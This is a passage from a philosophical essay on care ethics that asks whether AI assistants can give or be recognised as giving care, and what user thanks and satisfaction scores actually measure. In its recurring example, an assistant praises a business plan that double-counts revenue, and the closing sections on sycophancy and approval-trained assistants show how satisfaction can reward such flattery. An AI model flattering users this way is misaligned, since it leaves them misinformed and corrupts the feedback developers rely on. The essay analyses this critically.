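Bennett is therefore right about the recognition claim, though Kittay is right about a weaker one, since on Tronto's theory a carer who never finds out how the care went has left it incomplete. Bennett may also make Tronto's standard sound more settled than it is. Tronto calls the fit between phases only "one way to begin to judge" care, and concedes that conflict and scarce resources will usually keep care from being ideal. She can therefore say that the honest critic cared for the woman fairly well, even though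 he annoyed her and perhaps never learned that she corrected the plan. Noddings' formula doesn't allow that verdict, though her discussion of "half-caring" relations comes close to it.

### Institutions that care badly

Families, at least ideally, take for granted what their care is for, who has power over whom, and what each member likes. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, argues that hospitals, schools and home-care agencies have to work these matters out openly. She lists seven signs that an institution is caring badly:

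1. People assume that only misfortune makes anyone need care.
2. The institution treats needs as already known.
3. It treats care as a commodity and not as a process.
4. It keeps care-receivers from judging the care because they lack expertise.
5. It reduces care to hands-on care-giving, so those who should notice needs and take responsibility escape attention.
6. Its care-givers see its requirements as obstacles to care.
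7. Care work falls to people according to class, caste, gender or race.

The fourth sign describes an institution that has removed a check on its own care. Tronto observes that people talk to wheelchair users as if they were children, and that staff are likely to take a receiver's suggestions as resistance or obstruction. If the institution misread the need at the start, it won't listen to the people who could correct it.

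Tronto argues that people who think of care as a commodity will see it as scarce and want the market to distribute it. She objects most to the way this model makes people consumers first, which she thinks denies them the right to judge their own needs. Customers do choose, but only among the services on offer, so they have little part in working out what they need.

Tronto is sceptical of customer satisfaction scores, even though they give receivers a say, because satisfying consumers "may not be the same thing as providing care adequately". Market thinking assumes a customer who is rational, autonomous and well informed, and people who need care may be none of these. She complains that only the patient may fill in questionnaires about nursing, when relatives could know as much or more about its quality. She also points out that competition shows only that one provider is better than another,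 and both may be bad. Lambert gives much the same warning about people who pick the better of two AI answers.

Tronto takes a distinction from Kari Waerness that suggests where such scores might work. Necessary care is care that people could not provide for themselves, such as a doctor's. Personal service is something they could do themselves but would rather have someone else do, such as washing the car. The car's owner can see whether it is clean, so her satisfaction is decent evidence of good service, but a patient often can't tell whether the doctor was right. The woman with the business plan gives the orders, so the assistant seems to be providing a personal service. But if she couldn't have found the double counting herself, her high rating is poor evidence that the assistant looked for it.

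A score also leaves out most of what Tronto wants from a care-receiver's response. If the woman who preferred to feed herself gave three stars, the reason could be that the volunteer had insisted on feeding her or that the soup was cold.

Tronto thinks every caring institution must have a place where people can argue about what the needs are, because needs change and professionals have their own agendas. She recommends that home-care aides, who work alone in separate households, get paid time to meet, compare notes and influence the rules they work under. She also describes a very frail woman with osteoporosis who refuses to move into assisted living because the local institutions do not allow pets and she would lose her dog. A survey of those institutions' residents would miss her objection because she does not live there.

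## Whether care needs to be completed at all

Suppose the frail woman with the dog did move into assisted living. The staff might keep her safer than she was at home, but she might hate every day there. Tronto could call this care that went badly, while Eva Kittay would doubt that it was care at all. In a passage that Bennett quotes, Kittay writes that what we do is "not yet care" until another person takes it up as care.

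Kittay has defended this thesis most fully, and several philosophers have since tried to refute it. Their disagreement is partly about how to use the word "care" and partly about how much authority the cared-for should have in judging whether they have been cared for.

### Care as an achievement

Kittay's argument about the word "care" starts from Gilbert Ryle, who in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) separated task words, such as "hunt" and "treat", from achievement words, such as "find" and "cure". A man can search diligently for his keys, but it makes no sense to say that he diligently found them, because "found" means that his search succeeded, not that he did something further. If the keys turn out to be someone else's, he hasn't found his own, however sure he was. Ryle adds that people can normally say straight away what they are trying to do, but may have to investigate to learn whether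 they have done it.

Kittay thinks "care" is like "cure" in that both require a result. A doctor can treat a patient who stays ill, but she has cured him only if he gets well. Likewise, a carer has cared for someone only if he receives her attentions as caring, though Kittay admits that this result is less clear-cut than a cure. She writes CARE in capitals for this demanding sense, which leaves the ordinary word for the work nurses do, whether or not it succeeds.

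Kittay imagines pouring a glass of clear liquid over a parched plant without knowing that the liquid is vinegar. She expects most people to agree that she has failed to care for the plant, despite her good intentions. Steyl (2019) discusses this example at some length in *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care*.

Most people probably would agree, but the example supports less than Kittay needs. It suggests that care has to do some good. It can't show that anyone has to recognize the good, since a plant recognizes nothing. These are separate requirements, and Kittay has both. Butchart, Krumenacker and Baig (2021), in *Different approach to medical decision-making in difficult circumstances*, apply her theory to the rationing of scarce treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they list three conditions for full care:

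1. the carer intends to care, out of concern for the other person;
2. the other person actively takes up the care; and
3. he benefits from it.

The vinegar fails the third condition. Kittay needs a different argument to defend the second condition, and she draws it from the experience of disabled people.

### Uptake and paternalism

In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) describes what many disabled people dislike about care. Somebody who needs help with washing and dressing has to live alongside helpers who control small, intimate details of her life. The British Council of Organisations of Disabled People complained that many disabled people had been turned into passive recipients of professional intervention because others thought they needed to be "looked after". Campaigners for independent living answered that independence means making your own decisions,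 and assistance is a tool for carrying them out.

Kittay takes the complaint seriously but doubts that a theory built around independent choice is the remedy. In her view, such a theory leaves out people like her daughter Sesha, who was 40 at the time, doesn't speak and needs help with everything. It also reduces the carers who wash and dress them to mere instruments. Kittay uses uptake to give someone like Sesha a say without requiring her to be independent. In Potma's interview, she explains that care is completed when the person "in some way" endorses what the carer is doing. This separates care from what she calls maternalism, in which carers assume they already know what is good for you.

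Kittay illustrates this with Peggy, one of Sesha's carers, who was trying to get her through some exercises that a therapist had prescribed. Sesha took no notice. Only when Peggy followed Sesha's eyes did she realize that Sesha was watching a leaf fall. The exercises may have been what Sesha's body needed, but on Kittay's account Peggy couldn't care well for her without finding out what held her attention.

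An adult who can say yes or no can easily endorse care. Kittay has to stretch the idea to cover everyone else. For example, she counts an unconscious person's body as taking up care. A person whose mind is undeveloped or temporarily impaired may acknowledge the care only later. Butchart and colleagues report that if the person can't understand at all, the carer may rely on what the person would endorse if she could, provided the carer keeps reassessing the care from that person's point of view. Kittay accepts that nobody may know for long periods whether the care has succeeded.

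Parents live through such periods, telling themselves that their children will thank them later. Kittay replies, "If they don't thank you later, maybe what you did wasn't care." She treats missing thanks as evidence against the parent, but she doesn't say that receiving thanks proves the parent right, and her other two conditions would prevent her from saying so.

If a carer's success depends partly on the cared-for, the cared-for has some power over the carer and can misuse it. Kittay has accordingly written about a duty to receive care graciously, which she connects with an idea of the self on which our well-being is tied to other people's. On this view, receiving graciously matters along with giving generously. But Butchart and colleagues note that offering care doesn't oblige anyone to accept it graciously, because carers can do too much or fail to help. Presumably the duty rules out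 pushing away a good nurse out of pride or spite.

Even in this limited form, the more conscientiously people observe the duty, the less a carer can learn from their thanks. A patient who believes she ought to be gracious may smile at the nurse whatever she thinks of her care.

### Vague signs and faked ones

Bennett thinks a carer has very little evidence of whether her care has been received. Noddings' list of possible signs is so broad that it is hard to say what she would exclude. If a student starts working eagerly on a project, his teacher can't easily tell whether her care contributed or whether he has just made a new friend. Bennett adds that relying on such signs pushes carers toward generalized care, although care ethicists tell them to attend to the particular person.

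That last point seems backwards. Noddings' list is loose because people differ, and a stricter list would push carers harder toward the typical case. A mother who has known her baby for six months can interpret a wriggle that means nothing to a stranger. The worry about causes is more serious, and it gets worse with distance, because someone who knows little else about the student can't rule out the new friend as the cause.

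People also hide that care has failed. Bennett thinks people commonly spare the feelings of someone who has tried hard, and Noddings herself describes several convincing imitations of reception. A carer may therefore never find out that she has failed.

But a carer can fail without knowing it. The man with the wrong keys hasn't found his own, even if he never tries the door, and Kittay can likewise say that a carer has failed if the patient smiles only out of kindness. Faked reception therefore doesn't refute the definition, but it does make the patient's response unreliable as a guide, which is how Noddings wanted carers to use it.

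### Care, good care and the patient in a coma

Bennett also argues that Noddings and Kittay confuse care with good care. We call it care whether people look after one another well or badly. Nobody can cure a patient badly, which is one reason to doubt that "care" works like "cure". If we say that unrecognized care isn't care at all, Bennett thinks, we end the conversation just when the carer should be asking how to do better.

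Kittay answers some of this by reserving the capitalized word for a stricter sense of care, so she isn't denying that a clumsy nurse provides care in the ordinary sense. Her stricter sense does make care good by definition, which Tronto feared would suit colonial rulers. But nothing counts as care in that sense if the people receiving it reject it, which guards against the danger as long as somebody asks them.

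Bennett's stronger argument concerns a patient in a coma who develops pneumonia. His doctors treat it and it clears up, but he remains in the coma, unaware that he has been treated and cured. The comparison with curing therefore does not support the idea that care requires recognition.

Bennett also thinks caring is more like treating than curing, because it is ongoing. A daughter who has given her father his lunch hasn't finished caring for him. This argument is less persuasive, because keeping a secret has no natural end either, and people can fail at it.

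Kittay can reply that the patient's body took up the care. But if that means only that the antibiotics worked, it adds nothing to her separate condition that he benefit. She can also say that he would endorse the treatment if he could understand it, which is very likely true. But then the doctor is endorsing it on his behalf, and requiring uptake was meant to keep that judgment from people who are sure they know what is good for others.

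Bennett proposes that care comes in degrees. An action that passes some threshold is care, a better one may be good care, and care is optimal when the carer has done everything the situation allows. He prefers "optimal" to "ideal" to avoid suggesting that carers aim at a perfect essence. On this scale, the cared-for's response can affect how good the care was without determining whether there was any. Bennett leaves how to assess the degrees for another occasion, and isn't certain that anyone should try. He expects the threshold to be easier to find in nursing than in parenting. His proposal fits ordinary speech much better than an "if and only if" condition, but it offers little help to a mother who is unsure whether she is doing any good.

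### The two injured dogs

Even a carer who does everything right can have bad luck. In an example that Steyl and Bennett both quote, Stephanie Collins imagines two people who each find an injured dog and drive it to the nearest vet. One arrives in time, and the dog recovers. The other gets caught in traffic and arrives five minutes too late. Collins thinks it would be odd to call the first driver's action more valuable. It sounds even odder to say that only the first driver cared for a dog.

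Steyl sees that the example may not count against Kittay and Noddings. Collins challenges the idea that an unsuccessful action has no moral value, whereas Kittay and Noddings are making a claim about when the word "care" applies. Kittay even allows that somebody whose care fails only because the other person doesn't take it up deserves praise for altruism, heroism or good-heartedness, though not as a carer. She says that whether care succeeds depends partly on the cared-for and on conditions outside the carer's power, and she accepts this as a hard fact about moral life.

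Steyl instead defines a caring action as one that aims to meet a need bearing on someone's flourishing, a view he also defends in *Caring Actions* (2020). A nurse who gives a patient his medicine is caring for him whether or not he recovers. Steyl also mentions Karen Hesse's novel *Out of the Dust*, in which a fire badly burns a girl and her mother. Her hands still raw, the girl fumbles with a pitcher as she tries to give her mother water. Steyl thinks, plausibly, that the girl is caring for her mother even if she never quenches her thirst.

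Steyl suggests that care is good when the carer acts as she should, and ideal when it also meets the need. Bad luck can then prevent ideal care without making the carer's conduct any worse. He thinks that counting failed attempts as care also makes people more likely to ask who was at fault. If Kittay's plant owner had been cooking with vinegar and had left a glass of it near the plant, a wiser carer would have sniffed the glass before pouring. If she had no reason to be suspicious, nobody is to blame. Steyl complains that Kittay never raises the question of fault. That is a fair criticism of how she uses the example, though she could raise the question without changing her definition.

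Steyl and Bennett disagree about what Kittay and Noddings require of care. Steyl says they require it to meet needs. Bennett replies that they require it to be recognised by the person receiving it, and that both expect carers to turn down some requests. Kittay tells carers to refuse requests that would involve them in behaviour they know to be immoral. But if Butchart and colleagues have her conditions right, she requires both recognition and a benefit, so Steyl and Bennett have each described half of her view. The cases of the dogs and the burned girl count against requiring a benefit, and the case of the coma patient counts against requiring recognition.

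One condition can also be met without the other when the cared-for is awake and grateful. Suppose a man brings his sick mother a soup that she can't eat. Kittay herself says that a person may see her carer's sincere effort while knowing that it won't meet her needs, and that just experiencing someone's desire to care for her can contribute to her flourishing. Bennett uses this against the plant example, since a plant given vinegar gains nothing from the giver's kind intentions. But the mother recognizes what her son is doing as caring, so her case counts against requiring care to meet the need, not against requiring it to be recognized.

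Bennett agrees with Steyl that strictly requiring care to succeed is hard on people who lack resources. A parent who can't afford a child's medicine would not count as caring for the child, which is a strange thing for a feminist theory to imply.

### Whether endorsement protects anyone

Kittay mainly wanted to protect people from carers who think they know best. In *Does Care Need Completing?*, Engster (2026) argues that Kittay's standard doesn't do this effectively and can't reliably distinguish good care from bad.

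Endorsement could fail on both counts because carers influence what people endorse. Collins, in *Care Ethics: The Four Key Claims*, observes that relationships shape our values so slowly and strongly that we are often too enmeshed in those relationships to judge their worth. A woman who relies on one person for food, company and news of the outside world may come to endorse nearly anything that person does. If she can't speak, the carer also decides what she would have said.

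Kittay's best reply is that she never relied on endorsement alone. A harm that somebody welcomes still fails her condition about benefit, so the cared-for can veto care by refusing to endorse it, but his endorsement isn't enough to make something care. This answers half of the charge. The veto protects a wheelchair user who knows what she wants from a helper who insists on pushing her, but it gives the least protection to those who need it most, the people who can't refuse or have learned not to.

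Engster defends an objective standard in its place, based on Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care. Darwall held, roughly, that what is good for a person is what anyone who cared about her should want for her sake. A person can therefore be wrong about which life is good for her, and Joseph Raz agrees in *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006). Engster adds to this theory the care ethicists' demands for attentiveness, responsiveness and respect, so a carer who secured someone's good while ignoring or humiliating her would presumably not meet his standard.

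This sorts good care from bad more reliably, but it revives the danger that worried Kittay. Somebody has to work out what to want for the other person's sake, and the professionals who "looked after" disabled people usually had opinions about that. Engster's amendments reduce the danger, because a carer can hardly be responsive to someone without treating her refusal as a reason to reconsider. The difficult cases are those in which she keeps refusing and the carer, after reconsidering, still believes she is mistaken.

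### Four people

Four cases bring out how far these views differ.

- A paranoid patient believes that his nurse wants to poison him. She is in fact giving him the right medicine, kindly and competently.
- A woman's partner controls her money and decides which friends she may see. She welcomes this as devotion.
- A father won't let his daughter leave school at fifteen. She is furious, but thanks him ten years later.
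- An old man thanks his neighbour every day for doing his shopping. The neighbour, who likes having a hold over him, has convinced him that nobody else would do it and has hidden his daughter's offers to help.

The table gives the verdict that each view seems to imply.

| | Kittay | Bennett | Steyl | Engster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paranoid patient | Not yet care, though it may become so | Care, perhaps even optimal | Good care, and ideal if it meets his need | Good care, if it serves his good and respects him |
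| Abused partner | Not care, because it harms her | Poor care at best | Care only if he aims to meet her needs, and then bad care | Bad care |
| Daughter grateful later | Care, once she acknowledges it | Care from the start | Care from the start | Good care if it served her good and respected her at fifteen |
| Old man manipulated into gratitude | Not care, because the concern is missing | Poor care at best | Care only if the neighbour aims to meet his needs | Bad care, because it is disrespectful |

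Kittay's view is the least favorable to the nurse. If the patient's delusion lifts, he may come to acknowledge what she did, and Kittay can also say that he would endorse it now if he were well. But hospital staff can say the same of any difficult patient, and some of them are right. Bennett, Steyl and Engster can call the nurse's work good without waiting for the patient to recover. Steyl says that a nurse and an upset patient can be in a caring relation without mutual goodwill. On any of these views, the patient's fear is still a reason to check the medicine and to ask whether the nurse's manner frightens him.

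The abused partner's endorsement is sincere but should count for very little. Collins thinks a relationship is valuable to someone partly because that person values it, so she gives the woman's attachment minimal weight, which the harm greatly outweighs. Engster, reviewing Collins's book *The Core of Care Ethics*, presents this as her solution to the long-standing problem of how care ethicists can praise good relationships without endorsing abusive ones. Even minimal weight seems doubtful, since the woman's attachment may be what keeps her in the relationship. Collins doesn't want to leave the decision to the community either, because its norms may give women too little voice. An outsider would do better to look at plainer facts, such as whether her partner hurts her and whether she could leave.

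The grateful daughter is a harder case. If her thanks at twenty-five turned her father's refusal into care, then whether he cared for her at fifteen depended on something that happened ten years later. Such dependence is possible, since whether someone bought the winning ticket on Monday can depend on Saturday's draw. But if the daughter had died at twenty-four, still angry with him, it would be hard to conclude that he had therefore never cared for her. Her thanks make more sense as evidence that he cared for her than as the thing that completed his care. Kittay's remark that people may only later acknowledge actions as caring is consistent with this reading.

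But late gratitude also has a weakness as evidence. People grow into the lives others choose for them, so a daughter whose father had let her leave school might have thanked him just as warmly. What her thanks show depends partly on whose standards the father was applying. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own outlook from those mistaken only by a standard outside it. If the girl already wanted to be an engineer and was merely sick of school, her later thanks confirm something she had reason to accept at fifteen. But if she wanted nothing school could give her, and her father spent ten years trying to change her mind, her thanks mainly show that he succeeded.

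On all four views, what the neighbour does isn't good care, even though the old man is grateful, gets his shopping and probably enjoys the company. Steyl notes that some needs require only the belief that somebody cares, so a person who is pretending can meet them. To say that the old man hasn't really endorsed what his neighbour does, Kittay needs a way to tell real endorsement from manufactured endorsement. One natural test is whether he would still endorse it if he knew how his endorsement came about. He would probably stop thanking his neighbour if he found out about his daughter's offers.

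### What remains of the thesis

Care can't be defined by its reception. To include coma patients, Kittay has to count bodily and hypothetical uptake as reception, and then a person can take up care without responding in any way that he or anyone else would call recognition.

The objections threaten Noddings' formula less because it is narrower than Bennett makes it. His recognition claim specifies when A has cared for B, whereas her formula specifies when two people are in a caring relation. It lists "W cares for X" as a separate condition, which would be redundant if W couldn't care for X without X recognizing it. On this reading, the nurse cares for her paranoid patient even though they have no caring relation. None of the objections refutes that, but it is a modest claim, and someone who mainly wants the patient to get well may not mind much that the relation is missing.

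Reception is more plausible as a part of good care than as a requirement for care at all, at least for people who can respond. Although she eats the same dinner, the woman who wanted to feed herself gets worse care from a volunteer who feeds her, partly because she objects. Bennett's degrees and Engster's demand for respect both allow for this. But a refusal that comes from a delusion should count less against the care than a refusal from someone who knows what she wants.

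None of the objections stops reception from counting as evidence about the care. Steyl, who doesn't think care has to succeed, still expects even the wisest carers to consult the people they care for, because those people have special knowledge of their own needs. The strength of the evidence varies a great deal. A refusal gives the carer a reason to look again, even if she turns out to have been right. Thanks count for more when the person knows what the carer did and could have complained without losing anything. The old man doesn't know about his daughter's offers, and the woman who thanks an AI assistant for praising her business plan doesn't know that the plan counts some of the revenue twice.

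## Whether a user can receive care from a system that may not care

Suppose the assistant that found the double counting also told the woman it could see how much her business meant to her, and this made her feel cared for. Her feeling bears directly on only the second of the two conditions in Noddings' formula, that X recognizes W's care. It would give an outsider evidence of the first, that W cares, only if people were more likely to feel cared for when somebody really cared for them.

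Among friends, feeling cared for is often a sign of being cared for, because pretending to care is tiring and few people keep it up for long without a motive. With an assistant the link is much weaker. Developers train assistants partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of warmth, so a warm reply is likely whether or not the assistant cares. If nine in ten users would feel cared for by an assistant that cared, and nine in ten by one that didn't, then learning that a user feels cared for doesn't change the odds that the assistant cares.

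The woman's feeling also means different things depending on who or what W is.

### If the assistant cares

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether AI systems have inner states. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, argue that nobody on the AI side waits for the user, misses her or cares about her. The model computes only when an input arrives. It can seem to remember last week's conversation because other software has added the text to its input. A good-morning message comes from a timer that prompts the model to write one.

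Much of this argument is about persistence, but Noddings' carer may need less of it than one would expect. When Noddings had lunch with the colleague she didn't respect, she felt what he felt only for the moment. A system that existed only while it was writing could perhaps attend to someone for that long, though it is harder to say what projects of its own it would set aside. Fabes and colleagues also hold that the model's computation is not a mental state in the human sense. An opponent could reply that a description of brain cells wouldn't include caring either.

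Even if the assistant cares, the woman might have believed the same of one that didn't, in which case her belief is true only by luck. A man who greets everyone as an old friend will sometimes be right, but it would be odd to say that he had recognized anyone. So even an assistant that cared might not be in a caring relation with her, at least if "recognizes" has its ordinary meaning.

### If people care through it

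A soldier who records bedtime stories for his daughter before he goes abroad is caring for her through a device, and nobody has to believe that the device cares. Perhaps an assistant works the same way, and the carer, W, is a person or group.

The psychologist Mark Thornton offers one candidate in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026). "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he says, because the model learned from the writing of countless people who were consoling and advising one another. He compares it to a livestock fair in 1906, where the average of hundreds of guesses at a cow's weight was very close to the truth. Averaging many people's attempts at comfort likewise removes much of the clumsiness. This may well explain why the words are good, but the people who wrote them were comforting somebody else and had never heard of the woman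 or her business plan.

The developers are a better candidate for the one who cares. An engineer may worry a lot about how the assistant answers people who are about to risk their savings. Noddings would probably call this concern for distant strangers, which rarely reaches completion. That seems a little strict, since someone who writes a book for the recently bereaved can care about readers she will never meet, and some of them will notice that she does.

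Even so, a user who thinks "it cares about me" is mistaken about who the carer is. If an old man thanks the delivery driver for groceries his daughter chose and paid for, he has received her help without recognizing her care. The woman's feeling is also poor evidence of what the developers want, because a company interested only in her subscription could train its assistant to write the same kind words.

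Commitments are easier to investigate than motives. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini and colleagues (2024) ask what would make a relationship between a user and an assistant appropriate. They draw their standards of benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care from good human relationships. One risk they describe is that people come to depend on an assistant in practical ways when its developer has made no adequate commitment to their needs. An outsider could examine this without knowing anyone's motives, for example by finding out what the company has promised users if it withdraws the product.

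### Care-washing

Some companies now say in public that they want their assistants to care. In July 2026, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney attacked this practice in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, a post on the blog of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They cite the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have and refers to genuine care and to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. They argue that such words carry the moral authority of people who look after children, the sick and the old, and that a company can take on that authority while mainly serving itself. They call this "care-washing".

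They have in mind a company that may keep people talking to its product when it would be kinder to discourage them, or collect data on the speech, movement and health of people in care homes. They also find it ironic that powerful, male-dominated companies are adopting the language of caregivers, mostly women, whom governments and businesses have long underserved. And they fear that people who accept that technology can "care" will expect less of care and more easily tolerate the absence of human company.

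The charge of care-washing doesn't depend on whether assistants have inner states. Even if Claude did care about its users, Anthropic could still advertise this to win trust it hadn't otherwise earned.

The best reply is that a company that talks about care gives its critics a standard to hold it to. If it promises only a working product, nobody can complain that the product ignored a user's wellbeing. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues accept some of this. They concede that the companies' language might make caregiving more visible, and they welcome proposals that developers publish how their systems are meant to behave. Their institute has also used Tronto's ethics in a project called Civic AI, whose principles favour attentive, responsive and accountable systems, so they can hardly object to the vocabulary itself.

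They want minimum standards and independent oversight, with a real part for caregivers in both. Tronto's example of British rule in India supports them, since the rulers also spoke of care, and it did little for people who had no say in judging the results. The reply therefore works for a company that lets users and outsiders check how its assistant treats people, but without such a check the language of care mostly just reassures.

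### If nobody cares

Psychologists have created the remaining case in the laboratory, sometimes without meaning to. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a complicated situation in their own lives. Each received a reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The experimenters also told each person that the reply came from a human or from Bing Chat, regardless of which had actually written it. The 456 people who finished the study rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the average was their score for feeling heard.

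Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from Bing Chat. In an analysis of the data from a Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, the real writer accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the scores and the label for about 6 percent, and the label mattered equally for both kinds of reply. Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects essentially cancel each other out.

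In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI system wrote the replies and only the stated author varied. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds, and read a reply that they believed came from an AI or from another participant. Those who believed a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic, by about a third of a standard deviation. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this with 272 people and a different model and found a gap of nearly half a standard deviation.

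*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the AI label counted against replies that expressed shared feeling or concern, but made almost no difference when the reply focused on understanding the person's feelings. This fits Noddings' view that people respond to an attitude as well as a service, since participants seem to have discounted the words most when the words implied something about the writer. Some people even chose to wait for a human who would read their story but not reply.

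In these studies, everybody who felt cared for by a human author was mistaken, since no human had written to them. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, also showed, without emphasizing it, that people can feel close to a partner who is paying them no attention. Their 492 students in Germany exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner they had never met. A language model or people in a laboratory had produced the partner's answers earlier, so nobody was reading what the students wrote. The students still came to feel closer to the partner, and telling them that it was an AI reduced the effect without removing it.

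Not every experiment finds a strong label effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to rate advice written for a friend whose relationship might be ending. The AI-written advice scored higher for quality (4.02 out of 5 against 3.58), and the label had no significant effect. But the raters were judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to mind whether the author cared.

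A user can also feel cared for without being mistaken about who wrote the reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) labelled every reply truthfully. In the last of their four studies, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. They chose the human 58 percent of the time. When they later read replies to one or two of the situations, the AI's replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

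One of the statements they rated was "Reading this response makes me feel cared for". They knew that ChatGPT had written some of the replies. A few may have thought that ChatGPT cared about them, but people can also agree with that statement because the reply was comforting, just as a guest may feel cared for in a well-run hotel without believing that the manager thinks about him. A high score therefore doesn't show that the user believes anyone cares, or that anyone does.

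### If care is a practice

Under Tronto's broad definition, correcting the business plan is care, regardless of what happened inside the assistant. If care also requires a caring disposition, that disposition might belong to developers who noticed that people lose money through such errors and took responsibility for addressing them. The assistant would then do the work, as a hospital's equipment does some of the work of nursing.

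The woman's feeling of being cared for would be part of her response to this care. The developers could learn from it how the help came across, such as whether the correction made her feel stupid. They would still have to look at the plan to learn whether it had met her need.

People can also benefit from support they don't see as care. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants then wrote about the incident to what they believed was either a coworker or an AI system, and all of them heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from the AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A second study with 1,099 people found the same pattern when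 the human was a stranger at a support hotline.

In a separate pilot study, people expected AI systems to be much less capable of empathy than humans, and also less judgmental. The message may therefore have calmed people more because they thought nobody was there to think badly of them. This seems to conflict with Rubin and colleagues, whose participants had fewer negative emotions when they believed a human had replied. The type of incident may explain the difference, since being told off at work is embarrassing and many other emotional experiences aren't. Raveendhran and Foulk measured feelings only immediately afterwards. The incident in these two studies was also imaginary, though they report similar results from real conversations.

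### Receiving help and recognizing care

A survey of users can only measure whether they feel cared for or believe that they are. It can't establish that they recognize an assistant's care, because nobody can recognize care that isn't there, and a survey of users can't show that the assistant cares or that somebody cares through it.

Receiving help is different from receiving care. A user receives help when she takes in what the assistant offers and benefits from it, and researchers can look for both without a theory of machine minds. They could ask the woman to explain the double counting in her own words, and check a week later whether the plan adds up. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) makes a related distinction in medicine, where empathic wording and accountable care need separate assessment.

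Noddings meant more by reception than receiving help, and for some users help will not be enough. The people who chose to wait for a human reader wanted someone to know what had happened to them, and a better reply from a machine would not have given them that. The woman with the business plan asked for something simpler, and her assistant's developers can find out whether she got it even if they never learn whether the assistant cared about her.

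## What thanks, ratings and satisfaction scores measure

Suppose the woman ends her chat by typing "Thank you, that was really helpful!" Her message establishes only that she expressed gratitude, which is one of five things that might be true of her at that point. The developers would like to conclude that their assistant helped her, but the message alone doesn't establish that.

1. The assistant met her need, so the plan now counts every sale once.
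2. She received the help: she took in the correction and is better off for it.
3. She was satisfied, because the answer was as good as she had hoped.
4. She expressed gratitude.
5. She approved of the tone, which was friendly and didn't make her feel stupid.

These can occur separately, though they go together often enough that people are tempted to use one to measure another. An assistant with access to her spreadsheet could delete the duplicated sales without mentioning it. That would meet her need, but she would have taken in nothing and might make the same mistake next year. Or she might fully understand the correction and still have an unsound plan, because the plan also underestimates the rent.

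A user's satisfaction depends partly on what she expected. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands*, a study of patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, makes this point about medicine, where satisfaction probably reflects a patient's expectations more than the quality of the care. A page of generic advice may delight a user who expected a one-line reply, but it may not delight someone who has worked with a good accountant.

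People also say thank you when they haven't got what they wanted. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) describes software that estimates users' satisfaction from the text of a conversation and gives reasons for its estimates. In one example, an assistant apologizes that the dates a user wants are unavailable and offers to look for others. The user declines and thanks the assistant. The paper presents this user as satisfied, and the highest-scoring reason is that the user said "Thank you". The user may have been happy with the service, but may also have only been polite.

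Evaluators often combine tone with other qualities in a single score. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to read a conversation and rate the user's likely satisfaction from 1 to 5. The model has to consider whether the user probably achieved her goal, whether she had to struggle, and whether the assistant was polite, and then reply with only a number. An assistant that was rude but helped the user achieve her goal could therefore get the same score as one that was polite but didn't.

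A warm tone doesn't mean the assistant is flattering her, either. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a reply sycophantic only if the user has revealed a belief, a preference or a view of herself, the assistant moves toward it, and the move deprives her of accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction she should have had. They suggest asking whether a knowledgeable, honest adviser would have said something materially different. An assistant could tell the woman that it sees how hard she has worked and then point out the double counting without being sycophantic. But applying the test requires knowing what is wrong with the plan.

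### Satisfied and helped

The business plan can turn out in four ways.

| | Helped | Not helped |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The assistant finds the double counting, and she is relieved to learn of it in time | The assistant praises the plan, and she thanks it |
| Not satisfied | The assistant finds the double counting, and she leaves annoyed but corrects the plan a week later | The assistant misses the double counting and lectures her about fonts |

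Developers could safely rely on satisfaction as a measure of help if nearly everyone were either satisfied and helped or dissatisfied and not helped. It becomes less reliable as more people are satisfied but not helped, or helped but dissatisfied.

Suppose 1,000 people each bring an assistant a plan with a serious mistake. The assistant finds the mistake in 600 plans, and their owners all fix it. It praises the other 400 plans. If 60 percent of the people it corrects and 90 percent of the people it praises are satisfied, each group has 360 satisfied people. A developer who picks a satisfied user at random has a 50 percent chance of finding someone the assistant helped, compared with 60 percent when picking from all users. Among the 280 dissatisfied users, 240, or about 86 percent, got help. In this invented case, satisfaction is evidence that the assistant didn't help.

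The result is very different if people can recognize empty praise. If only 20 percent of the people the assistant praises are satisfied, then 360 of the 440 satisfied users, about 82 percent, got help. Nobody can tell from satisfaction scores alone which situation applies.

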